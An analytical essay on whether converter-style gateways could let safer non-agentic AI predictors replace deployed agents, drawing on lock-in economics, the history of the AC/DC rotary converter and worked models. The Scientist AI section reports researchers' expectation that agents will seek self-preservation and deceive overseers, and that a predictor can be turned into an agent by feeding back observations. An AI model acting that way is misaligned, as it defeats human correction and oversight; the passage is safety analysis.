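# Gateway technologies and backward compatibility as a route for safer AI to replace agents

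## Gateways, agents and the replacement problem

A gateway technology, also called a converter, is a device or program that lets components of otherwise incompatible systems work together. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), the French version of a 1988 paper by the two economists, introduced the concept with an example from American electricity supply, the rotary converter between direct and alternating current. The idea may also be relevant to a problem in AI safety. Many companies now give work to AI agents, systems that choose actions, often over many steps, to achieve a goal. Some researchers think a system that only predicts, and does not act, would be much safer. If they are right, somebody still has to introduce the safer system where agents already do the work.

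An imaginary wholesaler of machine parts has given its returns desk to an agent. Its engineers wrote some forty small tools for the agent to do things like look up an order, book a courier or pay a refund. The security team decided which refunds the agent may pay alone and which need a signature. Clerks learned to read the agent's logs, and the auditors built their yearly check around them. Then a vendor offers a system with a better safety case, which takes a question and returns a probability but never pays a refund. The wholesaler has nowhere to connect it, because its software needs an instruction to refund an order and the new system would return a number such as 0.83.

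### Why a better system can arrive too late

An agent's installed base is the users, equipment, software and skills already committed to it. This includes the tools, permissions and habits at the returns desk, as well as the other companies that run the same agent, and the wholesaler benefits from those companies. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a survey of how products come to work together, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) distinguish two such network benefits. Users gain directly when they can communicate with more people, and indirectly when a large base attracts more suppliers of complementary goods. The wholesaler's gain is mostly indirect. Couriers and payment firms write connectors for the agent because many companies use it, and each new connector makes the agent more useful at the returns desk.

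Leaving would also cost money, because engineers would have to rewrite the forty tools, clerks would have to learn a new system, and the auditors would have to start over, all while parcels keep coming in. These are called switching costs. Lock-in occurs when switching costs and network benefits keep users on a technology even when a better one exists.

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, and Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, restate it compactly. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Some adopters by nature prefer A and others prefer B, but all of them also gain from every earlier adopter of whatever they choose. Consider someone who prefers B. Let *a* be her liking for A, *b* her greater liking for B, and *s* the value to her of each earlier adopter. If *m* people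 have already taken A and *n* have taken B, she will choose A against her own taste when

*a* + *s* × *m* > *b* + *s* × *n*,

which is the same as saying that A's lead, *m* − *n*, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. From then on both kinds of adopter choose A, the lead only grows, and B is finished. Arthur's own example was the video recorder: once VHS had pulled far enough ahead of Betamax, shops stocked tapes for VHS alone.

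The threshold for lock-in can be low. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with *b* at 0.8, *a* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.01. With those values, a lead of just over sixty adopters locks in a market of 10,000. They then tried to reverse the lock-in. Once A held two-thirds of a market with more than 2,000 adopters, they made everybody's liking for B ten times stronger and for A ten times weaker, as if B had had a technical breakthrough. A stayed locked in every time. Forcing a reversal took a further tenfold change in the parameters. Setting *s* to zero, so that the people who preferred B no longer cared how many others had chosen A, did tend to bring competition back.

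That result is the best reason to consider gateways here. On this model, once agents have a large enough lead, a safer AI system may change nothing even if it is much better, but reducing the advantage agents get from their installed base might. A converter might do this, because it gives the newcomer's users some of the benefits of the incumbent's base. Hans Werner Gottinger, writing on technology adoption in networks, says that adapters sometimes prevent lock-in.

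Arthur's model is simple, though, and small changes to it can make lock-in less likely. When Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar let adopters ignore any lead smaller than five per cent of the market, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. The historical evidence is also contested. Farrell and Simcoe report the long dispute over whether the QWERTY keyboard was worse than the alternatives it beat, and add that natural experiments that might settle such questions are hard to find. The wholesaler also differs from Arthur's adopters, who choose once and have nothing to rewrite, because it already has forty tools. Even if no other company used its agent, it would still face the cost of replacing those tools, so a useful converter has to preserve the company's own investments as well as its access to other people's.

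### Converters, compatibility and common standards

A one-way converter gives the users of one system access to the other, and a two-way converter gives both groups access. Engineers also call these simplex and duplex converters, as in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* (Sen, Jin and colleagues, 2009). The wholesaler needs only a one-way converter, because it wants the predictor to be able to use the agent's tools but doesn't need the old agent to be able to use whatever people later build for predictors.

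Whether a converter works in one direction or both affects who pays for it. In *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, Choi (1995) shows that each group of users will try to leave the purchase of a two-way converter to the other, since both benefit whoever buys it. He notes that one-way converters avoid this problem because only their owners benefit. That is encouraging for the wholesaler, but Choi counts only network benefits. If a safer system at the returns desk also reduces risks to strangers, the company that pays for the converter still does not receive the whole benefit, so it may buy too late or not at all.

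Backward compatibility is the property that lets a new system work with the equipment, software or habits built for the old one. A games console has it if it plays the previous console's games. Farrell and Simcoe describe it as a tactic for firms that have fallen behind, because it gives a new platform complements from the first day. A vendor could build backward compatibility into a predictor, or a third party could sell a separate converter that adds it, with much the same effect at the returns desk.

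A common standard requires both sides to adopt one design, as makers of nuts and bolts do with thread sizes. A committee, a dominant firm or the winner of a market fight has to bring about that agreement. A converter needs no such agreement. Each side publishes the specification of its own interface and lets the other build the converter, so that, as Farrell and Simcoe put it, no single party bears the full cost of switching. Converters usually lose some performance, and Farrell and Simcoe think a dedicated standard may serve better for interfaces that carry heavy traffic. That warning could apply to agents, since an agent may use its interface many times in a single task.

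The wholesaler could also run both systems side by side and use each for what it does best, which economists call multi-homing. This becomes less attractive as adopting each platform takes more money and work, and adopting an agent properly, with permissions and audits, takes a fair amount of both.

### What happens inside an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its affordances (the range of actions open to it). A non-agentic predictor, by contrast, estimates how probable statements are and is not trained to influence outcomes.

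The agent at the returns desk is not one thing, and the whole idea of gradual replacement rests on that. Its decision core is the part that chooses the next action, in practice usually a large language model. Around the core sits a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools and releases or withholds outputs. The agent interface consists of the formats through which software sends the agent its task and context and receives its actions. One turn at the returns desk goes like this:

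1. The scaffold assembles a text for the decision core. It contains the task (settle return 4471), the company's rules, a list of the available tools with the details each one requires, and the history of everything done so far.
2. The decision core produces a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and fills in its details. Here it names the order look-up and gives the number 4471.
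3. The scaffold checks the call against the wholesaler's permissions and runs the tool.
4. The tool returns its result: the customer paid 140 euros and the part came back cracked. The scaffold adds this to the history and starts the next turn.

On the next turn, the core might call the refund tool or ask a clerk for a photograph. The loop ends when the core writes a closing message instead of calling a tool.

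The decision core only reads and writes text, while the scaffold handles all access to the order database and the bank account. So anything that reliably produced a valid and sensible tool call at step 2 could, in principle, replace the core, and the forty tools would run as before. A predictor does not produce tool calls, but a converter program between the predictor and the scaffold could turn possible calls into questions, collect the probabilities and write out a call by some fixed rule. A much smaller change would keep the agent's core and add a guardrail between steps 2 and 3, which would estimate the harm of each proposed action and block any action above a set threshold.

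### The Scientist AI proposal

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a research counterpart to the vendor's safer system. It is non-agentic and has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announced the non-profit he founded to pursue such work, Bengio adds that the system should keep no memory or state between questions. A formal safety argument followed in 2026. Bengio and colleagues are worried about how developers train agents. They argue that nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes, and that a system can behave well in every test and still have learned a goal other than the intended one, which shows only after release. Almost any goal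 is easier to reach for an agent that nobody can switch off, so they expect agents to try to preserve themselves even if nobody asked them to, and to deceive people for as long as people are able to intervene. They do not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they argue for caution because of that uncertainty and because they think the outcome could be as severe as human extinction.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, guarding agents by checking their proposed actions, and assisting research on still more capable AI. None of these involves taking over an agent's existing job. The guardrail comes closest, since they expect Scientist AI to "interoperate with agentic AI systems" and to judge candidate actions, but the agent still does the choosing. Bengio does say in his announcement that a later aim is to explore how the same foundation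 could be used to design safe agents.

The 2025 paper warns that a bad actor could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, then continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action. This warning is awkward for anyone who hopes to go further because, apart from the bad intent, the process is very close to the loop at the returns desk.

### Three claims to test

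The gateway route depends on three claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

The gateway approach assumes that a predictor can work behind an agent interface. The converter between them has to find good candidate actions, turn them into questions the predictor can answer, and do both quickly and cheaply enough for ordinary work.

Another is that a company can replace an agent's parts in sequence. The wholesaler might begin with a guardrail, then use the predictor to decide on small refunds, and retire the old core only at the end. This requires every intermediate arrangement to work well enough for the company to keep using it, perhaps for years.

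The last of the three is that this route costs less than a full switch and keeps the safety that was the reason for switching. It looks like the hardest. The economics of converters gives some grounds for doubt, in addition to the warning about feeding observations back. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the availability of converters can make market outcomes worse, and that a technology's sole supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Sen and colleagues point out that a converter may also help the incumbent by reducing the harm it suffers when some of its users leave. Similarly, a converter that makes predictors usable at every returns desk could make it more comfortable to keep building everything around agents.

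A short search found no published work that joins the economics of gateways to the design of non-agentic AI, though economists have applied the idea of lock-in to AI. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) measured the variety of topics in a large archive of AI preprints and found that it had stagnated in recent years, with research involving private companies less varied and more influential than academic work. The paper also explains how such narrowing can reinforce itself. Graphics chips made for video games happened to suit deep learning, its success drew investment, and the investment paid for more of the data and computing that deep learning needs. This suggests that AI is open to lock-in, but the evidence concerns what researchers study and is little help in estimating what it would cost a company to replace an agent it already runs.

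The step from converters for electricity or files to a converter for decisions is therefore an inference, and the analogy is weakest on safety. Economists measure how much performance a converter loses. In Choi's model, *q* is the share of the network benefit lost in conversion. A predictor behind an agent interface could also acquire goals, even though their absence was the reason to install it. Neither Choi's model nor that of Sen and colleagues has a term for this loss.

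## Case history: the converter between direct and alternating current

David and Bunn's example is the American electricity industry of the 1880s and 1890s, where direct and alternating current systems competed for the same customers and neither could use the other's generators or motors. The case also shows what happened to the older system, direct current, over more than a century, which nobody can yet observe with AI agents.

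### Two systems with separate equipment

Thomas Edison supplied American cities with their first central power stations. His system used direct current, which flows one way along a wire. His Pearl Street station opened in New York's financial district in 1882 and supplied customers at 110 volts. According to Millard (1992), in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, Edison chose that voltage because higher ones made his lamps unsteady and shocks more dangerous. He also designed the rest of the system, including underground conduits, junction boxes, fuses, meters and switches. ETHW's *Edison and Pearl Street* recounts that he set up companies to make most of it. Millard cites an estimate of 121 Edison central stations by October 1887.

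The weakness was distance. A wire wastes power in proportion to its resistance and to the square of the current, and at a low voltage it takes a large current to deliver much power. Suppose a station has to deliver power *P* at voltage *V* over a distance *d*, and can afford to lose only a fixed share of it on the way. The copper it needs is then proportional to

*P* × *d*² / *V*².

A longer line needs more wire and also thicker wire, so going twice as far takes four times the copper. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the copper needed to a hundredth. At 110 volts, transmitting power much beyond a mile cost too much. Edison's later three-wire layout extended the range, though Millard puts the maximum radius at about six miles. The price of copper also doubled between 1886 and 1888, after a French syndicate cornered the market.

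Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, which makes the transformer possible. A changing current in one coil induces a current in a second coil beside it, at a higher or lower voltage depending on the number of turns in each. A station can therefore raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. George Westinghouse's company installed its first such system in Buffalo in 1886. In the following decade General Electric built a line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, which ran 22 miles at 10,000 volts according to *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024). By the rule above, that line would need about a seventeenth of the copper of a one-mile line carrying the same power at 110 volts.

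For years, alternating current lacked a good motor. Nikola Tesla and Galileo Ferraris independently invented the induction motor in 1886–87, but early versions were hard to start and had little turning force at low speed, which trams and lifts need most. Direct-current motors supplied that force well, and engineers could vary their speed. Edison had correctly expected motors to be the profitable part of the business. Millard reports that during the depressions of the 1880s and 1890s, only tramway construction kept the electrical manufacturers and utilities going.

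Neither system could easily absorb the other. Direct current was too expensive to supply to distant customers, and an alternating-current company that wanted the city centre would have had to replace the tram motors, the lift motors and much of the network under the streets. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that David's early articles named network benefits and switching costs as conditions for this kind of persistence, along with the need for a technology's parts to fit one another, which makes gradual change impractical. Without a converter, a utility could not connect one alternating-current generator to a direct-current network and leave the rest alone.

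Some of the obstacles were political. Local governments did not want to give up their small networks to a distant power station, and the London municipalities' refusal ruined Sebastian Ferranti's plan to supply the city from a huge plant at Deptford. Fear of high voltage was another obstacle. Edison's engineers electrocuted dogs, calves and horses to show that alternating current was dangerous. Regulation prompted by such fears slowed its spread in North America and, by Millard's account, halted it in Britain.

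### One armature with two sets of contacts

In the generators of the time, a coil of wire turned between magnets, and its voltage reversed each time the coil passed from one magnetic pole to the other. The current inside the coil alternated as a result, even in a machine sold as a direct-current generator. The contacts between the coil and the outside circuit determined which type of current the machine delivered. Slip rings are unbroken metal rings joined to fixed points on the winding, and brushes resting on them pick up alternating current. A commutator is a ring cut into segments. As it turns, each brush moves on to a new segment just when the voltage reverses, so the current in the outside circuit always flows the same way.

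The rotary converter has one armature (the rotating winding) with slip rings at one end and a commutator at the other. Greenberg, in *Rotary Converter Power Technology*, describes how it supplied the New York subway:

1. A power station generated alternating current at 11,000 volts and sent it by cable to substations near the tracks.
2. A transformer in the substation lowered it to about 400 volts.
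3. This current entered the converter through the slip rings and turned the armature, as in a motor whose speed follows the alternations of the supply.
4. The same turning winding delivered direct current at the commutator, at about 600 volts, which went to the third rail.

The converter's shaft did not drive any other machine. The incoming and outgoing currents in the armature tended to cancel, so the converter wasted less energy as heat than a motor coupled to a separate generator, which also required about twice as much machinery for the same job. The converter was still expensive to run, because each substation needed a crew to start the machines before the rush hour, stop them afterwards and maintain them around the clock.

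A drawback of sharing a winding is that the two voltages stay in a nearly fixed ratio, so a utility that wanted to adjust its direct-current voltage had to add equipment. *Developments in conversion apparatus for Edison systems*, by the General Electric engineers Barton and Hambleton (1921), lists five methods that utilities had tried or were using, including special switches on the transformer and small booster machines.

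Engineers also shaped the new alternating-current system around the converter that connected it to the old direct-current one. A converter's speed in revolutions per second equals the frequency of the supply divided by the number of pairs of magnetic poles. At 60 cycles a second it needs either a high speed, which strains the machine, or many poles, which encourages sparks between neighbouring commutator segments. Two of the subway's three divisions therefore generated power at 25 cycles, and Greenberg says they did so only for the sake of the converters. Many stations ran their lamps from the same supply, and the lamps visibly flickered for decades.

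In return, a utility could keep almost all the equipment its customers used. Its old central stations stopped generating and became substations, which took in high-voltage alternating current and sent direct current into the existing local network. Tram companies and the owners of lifts and factories kept their motors. Even Niagara, which contemporaries saw as the final victory of alternating current, depended on this arrangement. Millard found that its largest customer, a traction company, converted the power to 600-volt direct current, and that the next largest, in Buffalo, converted it for both lighting and motors.

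### Induced invention, timing and small events

In David and Bunn's account, the converter was an induced invention. Engineers developed it because the rivalry between direct and alternating current created demand for a way to connect the two systems. It then helped end the rivalry, since buyers no longer had to commit entirely to one system. David and Bunn also argue that small events, and their order, strongly influenced how the industry developed.

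Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, points out an asymmetry in their account. The machine can convert in either direction, so it is technically neutral, but in practice it was used mostly in one direction and led to the adoption of alternating current for generation and transmission.

This makes sense if a converter removes only the disadvantages caused by incompatibility. Incompatibility had kept alternating current from supplying tramways and city centres, and converters made this possible. A direct-current station could in principle have used the same machine to supply alternating-current customers, but it would still have been small and burned expensive coal in the middle of a city. Once the two systems could exchange power, alternating current prevailed because it cost less to generate and transmit.

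Berg also says that innovations of this kind can relieve rival firms of the pressure to improve their own incompatible systems, as he says happened with Edison General Electric and Westinghouse. Gateways can also weaken the incentive to agree on a standard.

The dates only partly support the idea of an induced invention. Charles Bradley, an independent inventor, applied for his patent in 1887, the year Millard gives for the start of the rivalry. He can hardly have been responding to a long stalemate, since it was another four years before two European companies showed at Frankfurt that alternating current could drive powerful motors from 111 miles away. The later work shows clearer signs of demand. Benjamin Lamme developed better versions at Westinghouse, Charles Steinmetz suggested improvements for an aluminium works at Niagara, and Greenberg dates the machine's first use to 1894.

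Wise tells a story that suits the argument about small events. Bradley's attorney, Charles Curtis, who was also an inventor, told Bradley that the device was not novel enough to patent. Curtis's law partner had fewer scruples and got the patent anyway. In 1890 Thomson-Houston acquired Bradley's business and patents, and in 1892 it merged with Edison's company to form General Electric. When Lamme had his improved converters ready, Westinghouse learned that its main rival owned the basic patent.

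The story shows that chance decided who profited from conversion, but it doesn't show that chance decided whether conversion would happen. If Bradley had taken Curtis's advice, Westinghouse and General Electric might both have built converters freely, and perhaps sooner.

Timing is the stronger part of the case. Tramways were adding direct-current equipment quickly in the 1890s. Without a practical converter, each would have needed a direct-current power station nearby, so direct current would have extended its lead in generation as well as in motors. In Arthur's model of lock-in, this kind of growth makes a temporary lead permanent. This is conjecture, however, and it is just as easy to suppose that the same pressure would have pushed manufacturers to perfect the alternating-current tram motor earlier.

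Foresight also seems to have played a part. Puffert reports an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis that people who can foresee a better outcome and profit from it will usually find ways to coordinate on it. The backers of the Niagara project look like such people. They held an international design competition, hired one of the entrants as their chief consultant, and announced on 6 May 1893 that they would use polyphase alternating current, which sends several currents with staggered peaks along parallel circuits. If Greenberg's date is right, they committed to it about a year before any rotary converter was in service.

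### How much credit the machine deserves

Historians of electricity disagree about the converter's importance. Blalock (2013), in *The Rotary Era, Part 1*, says rotary converters were "mainly responsible" for the successful move from direct-current to alternating-current distribution. Wise gives the main credit to polyphase current and the induction motor, and describes the converter as a "seemingly obvious" step that fortunately already existed when it was needed at Niagara. Millard describes how utilities merged the two systems but never names the converter. He attributes the survival of direct current to the demand for traction, the politics of municipal ownership and the density of city-centre markets. He adds that engineers narrowed the gap between the systems by continuing to improve both, with higher direct-current voltages and better alternating-current traction motors.

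Distinguishing conversion in general from Bradley's device resolves much of this disagreement. Anyone could couple an alternating-current motor to a direct-current generator, an idea Wise calls obvious and well known. Utilities did so, and as late as 1921 Barton and Hambleton listed motor-generator sets next to rotary converters among the equipment that Edison systems used. Without Bradley's machine, utilities would probably have built the same mixed networks with larger substations and higher losses. Greenberg gives no percentage for the extra losses, so their size is hard to judge, and knowing it would settle much of the argument.

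Conversion itself was harder to do without. Millard describes mixed systems as the dominant form of electricity supply in the early twentieth century. By then, he says, their only serious competitor was the purely alternating-current system.

### A century of direct current in New York

The direct-current network kept growing for years after alternating current had become the preferred way to generate power. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) describes how utilities in New York closed their local direct-current generators and built substations that converted power from central alternating-current stations. They distributed alternating current mainly where customers were too sparse to cover the cost of direct-current cables. A company called United specialised in those neighbourhoods and expected them to become a large market.

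The expense of conversion eventually gave engineers a strong reason to look for an alternating-current street network that needed no converting substations. Thomas Murray, a leading New York utility executive, reported in 1915 that substations and cables made up half of the fixed investment in a direct-current system. The engineers' first attempts failed because they copied the direct-current layout, which just connected cables together with some overload protection. With alternating current, this layout unbalanced the transformers and made the network unstable. A system that began operating in Peoria, Illinois, in 1915 covered sixteen city blocks, cost as much as direct current and could go down after any single failure.

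The old direct-current network then lost some of its reputation for reliability when a failure blacked out Midtown Manhattan's Garment District in early 1919. By 1922 most urban utilities had confined direct current to the densest districts, were extending alternating current inward from the edges, and planned to replace direct current completely when they could. They wanted the new network to work with their existing alternating-current feeders so that they would not have to replace the feeders again.

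Replacement then took most of a century. According to the Associated Press, in *NYC Pulls Plug on Direct Current* (2007), the utility Consolidated Edison froze development of its direct-current system in 1928 but kept supplying major customers. It began eliminating the service only in January 1998, when more than 4,600 customers were left. By 2006 there were 60. Five customers remained at the end, and a company spokesman quoted in The American Spectator's *Tesla's Last Triumph* said the service was no longer worth the expense. On 14 November 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened, an employee cut a ceremonial cable to mark the end of the service.

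While both currents were in use, some New York apartments had AC and DC outlets that looked the same. Edison Tech Center's *New York City Historic Power Plants* reports that many people burned out appliances by using the wrong one.

Conversion alone does not seem to retire an old system. For seventy years after the freeze, Consolidated Edison let customers stay on direct current, and thousands did. Once the company set out to end the service, most of them left within about eight years.

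### What the converter displaced and what it preserved

Whether the converter destroyed direct current or rescued it depends on which part of the system one looks at.

| Part of the system | Late 1880s, Edison districts | Around 1910, large cities | After 2007, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Small direct-current stations in the district | Mostly large alternating-current stations | Alternating current |
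| Long-distance transmission | None | High-voltage alternating current | Alternating current |
| Street network downtown | Direct current | Direct current from converting substations | Alternating current |
| Motors in trains and older lifts | Direct current | Direct current | Often still direct current, behind a rectifier |

The converter helped displace direct current from generation but kept it in street distribution for several more decades. Some equipment never stopped using it. When the utility stopped converting current for its customers, buildings did the conversion themselves. According to a 2007 news report quoted by the blog Isegoria, the last building to lose the service now had its own converter on the premises, like thousands before it. The subway, whose third rail still carries direct current, had always done its own conversion. It replaced its rotary machines with mercury-arc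 and then solid-state rectifiers, which need no crew, and had retired the last rotary machines by 1999.

Over the century, the point of conversion moved towards the user, from the substation to the basement. In data centres it has moved into the equipment itself. Schneider (2008), in *Edison's Final Revenge*, counts five or six conversions between the grid and the computing circuits. They are needed because backup batteries and chips use direct current, while the wiring between them carries alternating current. He also reports that engineers had begun to distribute direct current around data centres again.

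Utilities first replaced the part that customers never saw, and the interface to the customer outlasted it by decades. A company replacing an AI agent might follow the same order. At the imaginary wholesaler's returns desk, that would mean changing the decision core early and the forty tools and the clerks' habits much later, or never. The history also gives a reason to expect that the company would run a mixed system for a long time and have to decide separately to finish the replacement.

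### Why this gateway worked

Engineers could measure the power lost in conversion by putting a meter on each side of the machine. A kilowatt from the commutator still drove a tram as well as a kilowatt from one of Edison's dynamos. Small losses do add up over repeated conversions. Schneider cites a study for the California Energy Commission which found that data centres used another 0.9 watts on power conversions for every watt they used to process data. Because the researchers could measure this loss, they could also reduce it. By converting to direct current only once, they improved efficiency by 5 per cent over the best alternating-current equipment and by 28 per cent over typical equipment. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the goals that a predictor might acquire behind an agent interface.

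Ownership also helped. Thomson-Houston and Westinghouse each sold both direct- and alternating-current equipment before 1892, and after the merger General Electric had Edison's old business, an alternating-current line and Bradley's patent. Such a firm could make money from the generators, the converters and the motors that customers kept. Many utilities were in a similar position, because they owned the downtown networks and wanted cheaper power to feed them. A firm that sold only the old system would have had more reason to obstruct conversion, like the sole supplier in Farrell and Saloner's model. In AI, the closest counterparts would be a developer that sold both agents and predictors, or a large customer that had invested heavily in its agents' tools and wanted something safer to operate them.

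Alternating current was also better at generation and transmission even before the converter connected it to the old networks. The converter gave utilities access to savings that they could see in their coal and copper bills. The comparison with Scientist AI is weakest here, because the main claim for a non-agentic predictor is that it is safer, and most of that benefit would not show up on its buyer's bills. In the 1890s safety was mostly an argument for the incumbent, since Edison's low-voltage system had the better reputation and regulators held alternating current back. The converter let utilities add the cheaper system while keeping the one that people trusted. A gateway between agents and predictors would instead have to bring in a system because it was safer, and the history of electricity has no example of that.

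## Economic models of converters between rival technologies

The rotary converter helped alternating current spread, but in some formal economic models a converter delays the new technology or keeps it out. The outcome depends largely on who pays for the converter and whether it works in one direction or both. A small worked example shows why, and most published models change one of its assumptions.

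### A tipping point among 100 users

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, 100 people each use either an old technology or a new one. The old technology is worth 2 to its user and the new one 4, and each is worth a further 0.1 for every user it can reach. A converter costs each user of the new technology 1. Its quality, *q*, is the share of a connection's value that survives conversion. The tipping point is the number of adopters of the new technology, *n*, above which the next person to choose prefers it.

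Without a converter, people reach only those who use the same technology. The new one is then worth 4 + 0.1 × *n*, and the old one 2 + 0.1 × (100 − *n*), which comes to 12 − 0.1 × *n*. The two are equal when

4 + 0.1 × *n* = 12 − 0.1 × *n*,

so *n* is 40. Even with twice the stand-alone value, the new technology needs forty users before it can grow without help.

A one-way converter with *q* at 0.8 costs each user of the new technology 1 and lets her gain 0.08 from each of the 100 − *n* users of the old one. Her total is then 4 − 1 + 0.1 × *n* + 0.08 × (100 − *n*), or 11 + 0.02 × *n*. Users of the old technology gain nothing from the converter, so their total remains 12 − 0.1 × *n*. The two totals are equal when *n* is about 8, which is the tipping point.

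If the converter works both ways, users of the old technology also gain 0.08 from each of the *n* adopters of the new one. Their total rises to 12 − 0.02 × *n*, and the tipping point is 25 adopters. This is still better for the new technology than having no converter, but it loses much of the advantage of a one-way converter.

With a two-way converter at *q* = 0.3, the new technology is worth 6 + 0.07 × *n* and the old one 12 − 0.07 × *n*. The tipping point is about 43, higher than without a converter.

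When forty people have adopted the new technology, the poor converter lets each of them reach sixty others at 0.03 apiece, which is worth 1.8. The converter costs 1, so each adopter gains 0.8. Each user of the old technology reaches forty people at the same rate and pays nothing, so gains 1.2, which is 0.4 more than an adopter gains. Buying the converter is sensible for each adopter, but together these purchases make the new technology harder to establish.

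For a two-way converter with price *c*, the general formula is

*n* = 50 − (2 − *c*) / (0.2 × (1 − *q*)).

The 2 in the brackets is the new technology's advantage in stand-alone value. A two-way converter lowers the tipping point below the 40 users needed without one only if *q* is greater than *c*/2, the price as a share of that advantage. At a price of 1, *q* must therefore be above one-half. A one-way converter can help at much lower quality. At 40 adopters, it helps as soon as it is worth more to its buyer than it costs, which happens when *q* is above one-sixth.

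The published work closest to this example is Andreozzi (2002), *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters*. An earlier model had suggested that superior technologies easily displace inferior ones because they need a smaller critical mass, another name for the tipping point. Andreozzi shows that critical mass also depends on compatibility with the existing standard, so a more efficient technology may need more adopters before it can spread. In this example, a new technology worth 4 without access would need forty adopters, while one worth only 3 with free one-way access built in at *q* = 0.8 would need about eight.

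A later paper, *A note on critical masses, network externalities and converters* (Andreozzi, 2004), is more pessimistic, according to the literature review in *Third-party Provision of Conversion Technologies in Network Markets* (Varé and Seifert, 2009). In Andreozzi's paper, converters do not make it easier to move to a superior technology, although a company may still want one to lower its own critical mass and raise its rival's. In the illustration, the pessimistic conclusion holds only for two-way converters that are poor or expensive.

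### Converters that remove the fear of being stranded

The hundred users look only at how many people use each technology today. Real buyers also try to guess what others will choose later, so a converter can slow the transition by changing those guesses too.

Farrell and Saloner had modelled such a market in 1986, without converters. In their model, users arrive one after another, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. Sen and colleagues point out that these users are otherwise identical, so one technology always takes the whole market. The installed base can keep people on the old technology too long, which economists call excess inertia. A few early adopters can also start a rush to the new technology, which is called excess momentum.

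Choi (1996), in *Do converters facilitate the transition to a new incompatible technology?*, added converters to this model and found circumstances in which they block the transition. Sen and colleagues attribute this to converters weakening the threat of being stranded. In the illustration, if ninety-nine people move to the new technology and one stays behind, the old technology is worth only 2.1 to her without a converter and about 10 with a two-way converter at *q* = 0.8. A buyer who expects everyone else to move has a strong reason to join them, but the converter makes that reason much weaker. If enough buyers reason this way, the move never starts.

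Varé and Seifert add that, in Choi's analysis, blocking the transition makes the market less efficient but can still improve consumer welfare. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a word processor, but it is less reassuring for AI agents, which can also harm people outside the market.

Models of other networks give similar results. Joseph, Shetty and colleagues (2007) used analysis and simulation to study how new network architectures might gain adoption. More efficient converters generally sped up adoption, but in some cases they hindered it.

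### When people want different things

Unlike the people in the illustration, who all agree that the new technology is better, buyers in Farrell and Saloner's 1992 model differ over which technology they prefer. Each buyer has to weigh the technology she likes against the one that connects her to the most people.

Farrell and Saloner found that converters can leave a market with less compatibility than it would have had without them, although the usual hope is that they let people have both variety and compatibility. *The Economics of Networks* attributes this loss to buyers who choose a converter and the "inferior" technology, when choosing the best technology would have brought more benefit to other users.

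The same invented prices as before can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose sixty people prefer technology A and forty prefer B, each by 3 points, and all of them have settled on A. Everyone can connect with everyone else, so the sixty get 13 each and the forty get 10, for a total of 1,180. Now suppose a two-way converter becomes available with *q* at 0.8, and users of B pay 1 for it. The forty move to B, where each gets 10.8. They do not take into account the loss to the sixty, whose connections to them are now worth a fifth less and whose score drops to 12.2 each. The total falls to 1,164.

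If the same hundred people had started out divided between A and B with no way to reach each other, the total would have been 820, and the converter would have raised it to 1,164. This matches Varé and Seifert's reading of the 1992 paper, in which converters raise compatibility and welfare only if the market was not already moving toward a single standard. Whether agents have become such a standard is debatable, since many companies use them, but through several vendors' products.

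Farrell and Saloner also found that a technology's sole supplier may gain by making conversion costly. In the tipping-point example, the owner of the old technology could push the tipping point back up to 40 by raising the cost of a two-way converter at *q* = 0.8 from 1 to 1.6. With a one-way converter of the same quality, it would have to raise the cost to 4.8. A newcomer that expects obstruction therefore has another reason to prefer a one-way converter.

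The owner of an interface can obstruct a converter without forbidding it, for instance by publishing specifications late. Farrell and Simcoe cite MacKie-Mason and Netz's argument that Intel did this with USB 2.0. Makers of peripheral devices could connect to the host controller, but Intel delayed releasing information about the link between the controller and its own chipsets, which gave it a lead over rivals on that side of the controller. Other economists see Intel's decision to spread USB as a platform owner helping the whole market, so its motive is hard to establish. Motives are also hard to establish in current disputes over access to AI models.

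### Who buys the converter, and when

Farrell and Saloner's model is static. In it, the owners of the less popular technology always buy the converters, and when the two technologies start out identical, the model needs an arbitrary assumption to settle which side buys. Choi set out to replace that assumption in his 1997 paper on two-way converters.

In the model, everyone starts with the old technology. A new one then appears without warning, and it is so much better that all newcomers, who arrive at a steady rate, choose it. Earlier users have already paid for the old technology and keep it. Converters work in both directions, so each group would like the other to pay for them.

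An existing user has no reason to buy at once, because at first there is hardly anyone on the new network to reach. While she waits she saves the interest on the converter's price, and she loses the benefit of the connections. She buys when the two are equal, after a time

*T* = (*r* × *c*) / (*b* × *q* × *m*),

where *r* is the interest rate, *c* the price, *b* the yearly value of one full connection and *m* the number of newcomers a year. (Here *q* remains the share of value that survives conversion, the reverse of Choi's *q*.) Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the converter costs 100, interest is 10 per cent, a connection is worth 0.1 a year, half of that survives conversion, and 100 newcomers arrive each year. The existing user then buys after two years.

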